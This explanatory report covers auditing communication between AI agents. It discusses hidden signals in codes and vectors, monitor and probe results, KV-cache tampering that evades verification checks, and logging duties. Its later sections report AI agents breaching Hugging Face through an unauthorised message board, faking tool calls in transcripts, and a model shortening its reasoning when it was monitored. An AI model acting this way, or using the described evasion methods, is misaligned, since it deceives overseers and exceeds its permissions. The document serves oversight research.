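Suppose the trait's strength in three datasets is 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and a skill's strength is 2, 6 and 10. The skill's average strength is larger, 6 compared with 1. Because the two strengths are uncorrelated, the formula divides each average by the variance of that strength, which gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. The estimate therefore points almost entirely at the trait.

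Egan and colleagues filtered their data with fixed rules and with GPT-4.1 as a judge, but animal preferences still transferred in all ten tasks, including summarizing news stories. For each test, they estimated the trait's direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight changes in the tenth. This eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance. When they instead exaggerated the change along that direction, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?", which revealed the trait.

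The formula produces a direction whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to inspect the result. The tests used only Qwen2.5-7B and gave the teacher the same instruction in every task. A trait that appears only in certain circumstances might not be consistent enough to find.

### Clipping, noise and projection

Some of these defenses have counterparts for vectors. Clipping, which limits every number in a hidden state to a fixed range, blocks extreme values as reliably as a blocklist blocks codes, but it still allows a huge number of vectors. Even if clipping ruled out half of the 65,536 values each number can take, the planner's 64 hidden states could carry 3.9 million bits instead of 4.2 million.

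Rounding and noise work by removing fine differences. Metere measured the effect of rounding on images, which, like hidden states, are long lists of numbers. Rounding each color value from 256 levels to 128 destroyed a signal in the finest differences, but a sender could still send as much by using slightly larger differences. Rounding to 64 levels blocked both signals, though each value could still carry 6 of its original 8 bits. A sender could also signal through the average brightness of each image. Metere's gateway rounds this average to eight levels, which limits the signal to 3 bits per image. Removing the signal completely would make every image equally bright. A gateway for hidden states would face the same problem, since the executor probably uses the large differences between vectors.

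Projection comes closest to blocking a topic. If v is a vector of length one that points in an unwanted direction, the gateway replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Apart from rounding errors, h′ then has no component along v. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction associated with a favorite animal from a teacher's hidden states, nearly all the subliminal transfer disappeared. To find the direction, they compared the teacher's hidden states with and without the instruction to love that animal, so they had to know the trait first. STIFLE doesn't require knowing the trait, but it works on changes in a model's weights, not on messages.

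Projection guarantees only that one direction is empty. The same information may be present in other directions, where a receiver could learn to read it. After the gateway removes one direction from a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions remain, much as blocking code 17 leaves 63 other codes.

Rewriting is harder to carry over from English. For English, a gateway can use a dictionary of synonyms to decide which differences to remove. For vectors, the operator would need to know which differences don't matter to the executor, and an operator who rounds them is only assuming that the small ones don't. The 64 codes have no dictionary either, but the operator can use message replacement to test all 2,016 pairs and find which codes the executor treats alike, at least in the situations replayed.

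## Text, codes and vectors audited side by side

Most of the experiments above tested only one kind of channel, so differences between their results could come from the models or tasks instead of the channels. A few studies have applied the same test to two kinds, but most of these examine reasoning that a model produces for its own later use, such as the codes in Ramji and colleagues' study, rather than messages between models.

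### Detecting reliance on a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written reasoning with reasoning in vectors, using versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One version gave only an answer. Another first wrote out its steps, as bare equations for math problems and as short sentences for questions about everyday life. Two more, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written steps with six hidden-state vectors fed back into the model as input. SIM-CoT was also trained with a decoder that learned to turn each vector into the corresponding written step.

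The researchers gave each model the same problem with and without a correct hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. If the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, they counted the model as relying on it. The monitors had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint. Some monitors were language models that read the problem and whatever text was available. Another was a probe trained on the hidden states at the answer. The scores below give the chance that a monitor ranks a case of reliance above a case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. All the monitors in the table learned from labelled examples.

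| Model's reasoning | What the monitor used | Math | Unfamiliar math | Everyday questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| None | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
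| Vectors (CODI) | Answer and tokens recovered from the vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Vectors (CODI) | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

(The scores on familiar data come from subtracting the published change from the published score on unfamiliar data, so the last digit may be off by one.)

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than the form of the reasoning. On math, the probe did about equally well on every model. On everyday questions, a monitor that read written reasoning did worse than one that had only CODI's answers.

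Written reasoning helped on math because a model that relied on the hint often contradicted its own work. In one case the equations came to 80, and the model then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last step in 79 percent of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4 percent of the others. On everyday questions, a model can write a plausible reason for almost any option, so a looser version of this check found a mismatch in only 26 percent of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7 percent of the others. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

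The first row of the table suggests a weakness in the test, because a monitor scored 0.87 on a model that had no reasoning to read. The hint was always right, so relying on it mostly meant solving a problem the model would otherwise have got wrong. A monitor could probably predict much of that from how hard the problem looked, which would make the different forms of reasoning appear more alike than they are. The researchers also had to train the models to use hints, because receiving one had originally lowered CODI's accuracy on math from 55.5 to 30.7 percent.

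Text also had two advantages that aren't in the main conclusion. Qwen3-14B, with instructions but no training for the task, scored 0.88 on the written math, and nobody could give it vectors to read in the same way. Probe scores also fell less on unfamiliar questions when the model reasoned in writing, from 0.81 to 0.76. The score of the probe for SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

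### A code designed to be readable

None of those models used codes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, built a system that does, called Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), and tried to make its codes readable from the start:

1. Software turns a written solution into a picture of the text. An encoder made for reading documents converts the picture into a short sequence of vectors.
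2. Each vector is rounded to the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries.
3. A decoder learns to rebuild the written solution from the rounded vectors. The same training adjusts the encoder and the codebook, so the codes keep information that the decoder needs.
4. The researchers add the codes to a language model's vocabulary and train it to write the codes for a problem, followed by the answer. The decoder keeps learning alongside, but its errors don't affect the language model.
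5. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers. It also rewards codes whose decoded text leads a separate, frozen model to the correct answer.

The Qwen3-VL-4B model wrote about six codes for each GSM8K problem and scored 48.0 percent after step 4 and 63.3 percent after step 5. Without the reward for useful decoded text, it scored 59.6 percent, so encouraging readability didn't reduce accuracy here. A version that reasoned in words scored 81.2 percent using 127 tokens.

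The decoded text usually has the right arithmetic but often gets other details wrong. A problem about Eliza's wages became a story about Ethan, a runner's meters became miles, and 45 slices of pizza became 45 people at a party. Some of these errors are unavoidable because six choices from 10,000 codes carry at most 80 bits, enough for roughly 25 to 50 tokens by the earlier estimate for English, and the decoder isn't given the question. It has to fill in the rest from what solutions usually look like.

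Chang and colleagues call these errors inconsequential because the answers were still right. But the errors would matter to an auditor who needs to know whose files the planner told the executor to delete. One of their examples is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the codes contain the model's working. In that example, a tree grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, and the question is when it starts to make money. The model correctly answered one year, but the decoded text multiplied 90 by 1.5 and then by 12, which doesn't lead to that answer.

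### Readable codes that the answer ignored

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its codes or vectors. They kept the question fixed, changed the codes or vectors, and let the model answer. They tested three systems: their own reproduction of DLR, trained only as far as step 4; Render-of-Thought (RoT), which reasons in 32 vectors; and CALR, their own vector system. The first six rows of the table give accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. The last two give the share of a written solution's arithmetic steps that appeared in the decoded text, measured on the full test set.

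| | RoT (vectors) | DLR (codes) | CALR (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| Replaced with another problem's | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| Replaced with one fixed sequence | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Replaced with random vectors | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Deleted | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Unchanged, but with the question removed | 2% | 1% | 61.9% |
| Steps recovered for the right problem | 1% | 53% | 74% |
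| Steps "recovered" for a different problem | 1% | 13% | 7% |

DLR's codes decoded to about half of the right arithmetic, but deleting them lowered accuracy only from 53 to 51 percent, a difference of six problems. The model was answering from the question. An auditor who read the decoded codes next to a correct answer could easily have thought the model had used them to reach it.

By contrast, RoT's answers got much worse when its vectors were removed, but vectors from another problem worked almost as well as its own and left 98 percent of the answers unchanged. The model apparently needed vectors of the usual kind in those positions but made little use of their content. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with caches on medical questions, where a deletion test alone would also have misled an auditor.

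So the receiver may ignore a readable code, or it may depend on a channel that carries no task-specific information. An auditor has to test for both possibilities.

The result for codes may not apply to the finished version of DLR, which Wei and colleagues didn't test. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, forcing that version to stop after four codes cut its average score on four sets of math problems from 63.2 to 50.8. This suggests that it used its codes, though the early stop may also have lowered the score by giving the model an unfamiliar input. To recover steps, Wei and colleagues used one standard decoder for all three systems. CALR had trained with that decoder, but RoT had learned to match the features of another image encoder, so the decoder may have missed some of RoT's content. The replacement tests don't depend on a decoder.

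CALR's results are evidence against the idea that DLR's codes are readable because they are discrete. CALR's vectors are continuous, yet they decoded better than the codes, and the answers depended on them. During training, a frozen reader had to recover the answer and the written solution from the vectors without access to the question, so the model couldn't succeed by putting the useful information elsewhere.

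Wei and colleagues also changed one intermediate result inside CALR's vectors. They took pairs of problems with the same final answer but a different first step, and moved a block of vectors from one problem into the other while the model was still reasoning. The final answer changed to match the borrowed step in 75 percent of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80 percent in another. This is much better evidence of what the vectors mean than a fluent translation would be, but the test required problems whose intermediate results the researchers already knew.

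Replacing written reasoning affects a model's accuracy much more than replacing some reasoning vectors. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters to reason in words or in five vectors, then swapped the reasoning between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent with words but barely changed with vectors, from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. The other three models lost 38 to 50 points with words and at most 3.4 with vectors. Part of the difference may come from written reasoning that explicitly states the answer to the other question. The models had also learned to reason on a different set of logic problems, where the vectors may have been more useful.

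### What probes recover

A probe can detect that vectors contain a piece of information without translating them, but the information that is easiest to find may be of little use. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* studied four agents that passed each other hidden states while working on math, science and programming. Probes identified the task and the agent's role almost perfectly, but an auditor's log would normally contain both already. The hidden states also indicated whether the answer was correct, most strongly in the middle layers. The hidden states of a single model working alone did too, so this signal wasn't evidence that the agents had told each other anything.

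*HyLaT* (2026) reports something similar for agents that exchange both text and vectors. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors from five datasets clustered by subject, although the model had received no subject labels. An agent's vectors in the second round also attended mostly to the other agent's vectors from the first. The paper notes that attention patterns aren't causal explanations. The plot can't show whether the receiver used the subject either.

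Probes can be more useful when the auditor knows what to look for. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) examined a vector-reasoning model with a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off). According to Ferreira and colleagues, probes detected misaligned reasoning in the vectors even when the model's output looked fine. But someone first had to label examples of that reasoning, and a probe trained for one kind of misbehavior may miss another.

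A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. In another experiment in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful requests, then shifted the hidden states so that the probes no longer recognized them. This changed the output as intended in 12 to 58 percent of cases for written reasoning, depending on the model, and in 0 to 10 percent for the reasoning vectors. The written reasoning had more positions to shift than the five vectors, which could explain some of this gap.

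### Turning vectors into sentences

Some tools are meant to let an auditor read vectors directly. The simplest, called the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Ferreira and colleagues took the top ten tokens for each of CODI's vectors. On math, these tokens often included numbers from the calculation, which is why they helped the monitor. On everyday questions, the most common tokens were words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally", and the monitor did no better with them than without. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder also failed on everyday questions and kept producing fragments that began with "People".

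Natural language autoencoders write whole sentences instead. They are trained to write descriptions that let a second model rebuild the hidden state closely, but they aren't directly rewarded for leaving out false claims. If "looking for a mug in the kitchen" and "looking for a mug in the hall" led to almost the same rebuilt vector, the training would barely distinguish them, even though the room might be the only detail an auditor cares about.

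Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for this problem in one released system. The rebuilding model acted as judge, comparing the vector it rebuilt from each description with the real hidden state, an advantage a human reader wouldn't have. In 320 comparisons, it always picked the true description over one from a different conversation. When the alternative was the true description with one claim made false, it picked the true one only 60.2 percent of the time.

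That second figure comes from 35 comparisons and is about one and a half standard errors above guessing, so it could be chance. The "true" descriptions were also the system's own output, which Denamganaï assumed to be accurate. All the false claims were about what was in the conversation, so an auditor could have checked them by reading it. Claims about what a model plans or intends are harder to check, and the experiment didn't include any.

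The failure doesn't seem to come from a private code between the two models. When an unrelated model reworded a description, the rebuilt vector moved only 2.1 percent as far as it did when the description was replaced with one from another conversation. Denamganaï suggests training the systems to distinguish true descriptions from near misses. In the meantime, an auditor could use a description to find out roughly what a vector concerns, though details may be wrong, as when DLR's decoder got the wage calculation right and the worker's name wrong.

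### Tampering with text and caches

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) compares text with KV caches when the evidence for an answer is split among several specialist models. Of 65 problems, a coordinator answered 22 correctly using the specialists' caches and 15 using their text. The seven-problem advantage is statistically weak, but caches also did better in larger tests with another model and dataset.

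A verifier that reads only the short text sent with a cache can't detect changes to the cache. A check on the size of the cache's numbers dealt with crude tampering but failed against an attacker who knew the coordinator's weights and kept the altered numbers within the normal range. That attack reduced the correct answers from 21 to 5, and on 100 problems from a second dataset it reduced accuracy from 47 to 16 percent, without setting off the check in either case. A trained filter did no better than discarding the same number of specialists at random.

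With a text channel, the verifier and the coordinator read the same message, so the auditor can at least inspect the message the coordinator reads. Text still isn't safe, because a specialist can send a deceptive message in plain English, and Brito and Baquero cite work on malicious instructions that spread from model to model through text.

The 64 codes have part of this advantage, because the verifier can see everything the coordinator receives if no cache comes with it. A gateway can also reject anything outside the list of 64, which rules out random or oversized vectors. An attacker would have to find a harmful sequence of valid codes. Vectors allow small adjustments in any direction, and an attacker with the coordinator's weights can calculate which adjustments do the most damage. That calculation doesn't apply as directly to a choice among 64 codes, so finding a harmful sequence is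 probably harder, but Brito and Baquero didn't test codes. A verifier who can't interpret the codes still couldn't recognize a false message.

For tampering in transit, the best defense they found was the signature check described earlier.

### What each question costs

The table applies the evidence to the planner's 64-position message. "E" marks a result from an experiment and "A" marks an argument or calculation. Many of the experiments used other models and tasks, so the figures are only a guide for this planner and executor.

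| Question | Access | English text | Arbitrary codes | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was sent? | Log | 192 bytes (A) | 48 bytes (A) | 0.5 MB, or 9.4 MB for a cache (A) |
| | Log and receiver | A few replays to check that the log accounts for the action; the usual reply matched in 84–92% of turns (E) | The same check (A) | The same check, if the operator kept every vector (A) |
| | Log and weights | An exact rerun to rebuild a lost message; exact kernels cut throughput by 24–36% (E) | The same (A) | The same (A) |
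| Was it produced as claimed? | Log | A signature, for changes in transit only (A) | The same (A) | The same; a check caught all 295 altered caches (E) |
| | Log and receiver | No further help (A) | No further help (A) | No further help (A) |
| | Log and weights | About 300 tokens to detect a compressed model (E) | Probably similar (A) | Fingerprints from two positions (E) |
| Is it unusual? | Log | About 39,000 tokens to detect a shift of 0.1 (A) | About 800 codes (A) | No practical number covers every shift (A) |
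| | Log and receiver | Little further help (A) | Little further help (A) | Little further help (A) |
| | Log and weights | About 100 trusted completions per prompt (E) | The same (A) | Trusted reruns, compared by distance (A) |
| What does it mean? | Log | One reading, which can miss a private signal (E) | Counts can't settle it (A) | Tens of thousands of vectors to match a known model, shown for text embeddings (E) |
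| | Log and receiver | 46 replays per message to test for a private signal (E) | About 20,000 runs to try every single change (A); replacement worked on two small networks (E) | Swaps with other messages (E), but no complete search (A) |
| | Log and weights | Probes, with labelled examples (E) | A decoder recovered 53% of steps from codes designed for it (E) | Probes, with labelled examples; descriptions that may miss a false detail (E) |

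Codes have no clear advantage over vectors when an auditor tries to work out what a message means. The best result for codes comes from a system that learned them from written solutions.

Few studies separate the effects of discreteness from those of training on language. Ferreira and colleagues' written reasoning is discrete, but its symbols also had meanings before the experiment began. DLR's codes come from pictures of English text, and its training differs from RoT's and CALR's in other ways besides rounding. It also uses about six positions where they use 32. A cleaner experiment would train the same planner and executor twice, with the same tasks and rewards, and round the vectors to a codebook in only one run. Auditors would get the same labelled examples and the same number of replays for each run. A third run, in which the planner had to use English words with their ordinary meanings,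 would show how much of text's advantage comes from the language.

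## What deployed agent systems record

Many of the tests in the table need a log of exact tokens, and some also need the sender's prompt or weights, or a copy of the receiver. An auditor of a deployed system has to work with whatever the operator's software recorded.

### Messages between agents

Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, measured how agents make contact under three protocols, MCP, A2A and ACP. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. A2A is the delegation protocol that Dangol recorded. ACP merged into A2A in 2025, but some systems still use it.

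To send the executor a task over A2A, the planner's software first reads the executor's agent card, a short document published by the executor's operator that describes the agent and lists its skills. It then sends a message made up of text, files or structured data. An MCP tool call consists of the tool's name and a list of arguments. Software on the connection can log all of this, along with the time and size of each exchange, as Varshney's software did.

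Neither protocol requires the sender to include its token numbers, random seed, model version or cached state. An agent card includes the agent's version number, but the developer can replace the underlying model without changing that number. So an auditor with a complete protocol log can read the planner's message but can't check by replay that the planner wrote it, because replay requires the seed and the token numbers.

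The card may also be wrong. Varshney gave one agent a card with the made-up protocol version 99.0.0, and the A2A client completed its task anyway, because A2A leaves version checks to a later stage.

The log of a conversation may not contain the card or tool list, because a client can save time by reusing a copy it stored earlier. This matters for replay if the planner's prompt included the missing description. Varshney found that each skill takes 24 to 107 tokens to describe, so the descriptions for an agent with 200 skills can fill 11 percent of a 200,000-token input.

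The protocols don't require messages to be in English either. The planner could send its 64 codes over A2A as structured data, or its 64 hidden states as a file. If the two models share a server and one passes its KV cache directly to the other, the protocol log may contain only the text sent with the cache.

Operators also use tracing software to record activity in their own systems. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, has fields for a model's name, its settings (including a seed, if the request specified one) and the number of tokens it read and wrote. Recording the text of messages is optional, partly because they may contain private data, and the standard has no field for token IDs. A trace can therefore show that the planner wrote 64 tokens at a certain time without showing which ones.

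### How much reasoning providers reveal

An auditor may also want to see the reasoning that led to a message. DeepSeek showed its R1 model's reasoning in full, while other providers gave only summaries. In 2025, asimovaddendum pointed out in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* that outsiders had few ways to check whether a summary matched the full text.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also returned reasoning as encrypted blocks. The customer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Only the provider can decrypt the block. The provider's servers can use a signature to reject altered blocks.

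The customer can log such an encrypted block exactly but learns almost nothing from it. Well-encrypted data looks random, so counting symbols doesn't help, although the block's length roughly indicates how much the model wrote. An auditor of the 64 codes can at least see which codes recur.

Providers have reason to withhold chain-of-thought text because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators and governments, rather than to everyone.

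They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, using five criteria:

- whether outsiders can get the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects the computation that the model really performed
- how much harmful behavior monitors catch
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

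All three companies received "full" for the last criterion and "partial" for the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting on all five criteria is feasible because at least one company has reported on each, but for four of the criteria this is true only if partial reports count.

Full reasoning can also become less useful to an auditor. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, compared with OpenAI's earlier models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), the model wrote shorter reasoning in one test when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow. Readers who couldn't follow it had to rely on OpenAI's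 interpretation.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A planner that sends a robot to find a mug probably wouldn't be high-risk, but the same planner would be if it coordinated agents that ranked job applications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

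These duties haven't started yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act doesn't list what a record of a message between models should contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

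An auditor can use logs of this kind mainly to answer the first question, what was sent, and only if the operator chooses to include the messages. Over time, the logs can also provide a baseline for spotting unusual activity. They don't have to include seeds or token numbers, so they may not be enough to confirm which model wrote a message.

The Act requires instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing what the logs mean. A regulator could argue that this provision obliges a provider to explain its 64 codes, but the logging duty does not require models to write to each other in a human language.

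Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that this threshold ignores how people run a model after training. A company that switched its agents from English to KV caches without further training would be no closer to the threshold.

### The Hugging Face investigation

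METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better records than the Act requires when it investigated the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and on 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most of the entries were fragments of files. The investigators reassembled these, which left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

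The investigators checked the transcripts against the board by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 percent of it because many had gaps.

These records showed that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model. The agents' reasoning, unlike message counts, also showed why they took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but hoped to learn how an automated test would score them. According to Infobae, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the work would have been much harder without the reasoning.

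Even in text, some messages were hard to interpret. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. Other messages seemed too short to follow, but the receiving agents understood them at once. METR suggests that these agents, as copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, already shared the necessary context. If so, a receiver can get more from a message than an outside reader does, even without an agreed private code.

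At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, also contained faked tool calls, where the transcript listed one command but a different one had run. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Making an exact copy or hash of such a log only preserves the false entry.

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. They couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it, though they thought major changes unlikely.

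Even a complete log in English can be too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a draft chart. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

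Logs alone couldn't answer other questions. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators couldn't change a message and replay the agent that received it, or test how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behavior. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehavior to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

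OpenAI has since agreed to longer visits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside groups in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

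### Disclosing a move away from text

If the agents had exchanged vectors, the investigators would have had no messages to read or search. Outsiders may not know when a developer makes such a change. In September 2026, the press reported that GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation without producing text. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) described researchers' fears that this would make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable, but OpenAI had not definitively confirmed the design as of Davies and Bearman's audit.

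A week after Kahn's article, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies should disclose:

- the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes
- whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's KV caches
- evidence of how well people can monitor the models, with outside experts reviewing it regularly, perhaps every six months
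- a policy on when better performance would justify making a model harder to monitor

The outside experts wouldn't necessarily have to see a model's architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

A developer would have to report on both depth and channels to cover all the alternatives to English. If its agents used the 64 codes, it could truthfully say that they don't exchange hidden states or caches, but the codes would still show up in the reported depth under the definition by Sheffield and colleagues that accompanies the proposal. Reporting on channels would be needed to catch shared caches because, as Redwood Research notes, passing on parts of a cache could allow worrying communication while barely increasing the depth.

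Other proposals cover messages between models in less detail. Davies and Bearman designed their five criteria for individual AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until other methods give as much insight. But it qualifies this with "all else equal", and developers are most likely to consider vectors when that condition doesn't hold.

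Disclosure doesn't stop a developer from going ahead. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. But an auditor who knows in advance that two models will exchange caches can ask the operator to start storing them.
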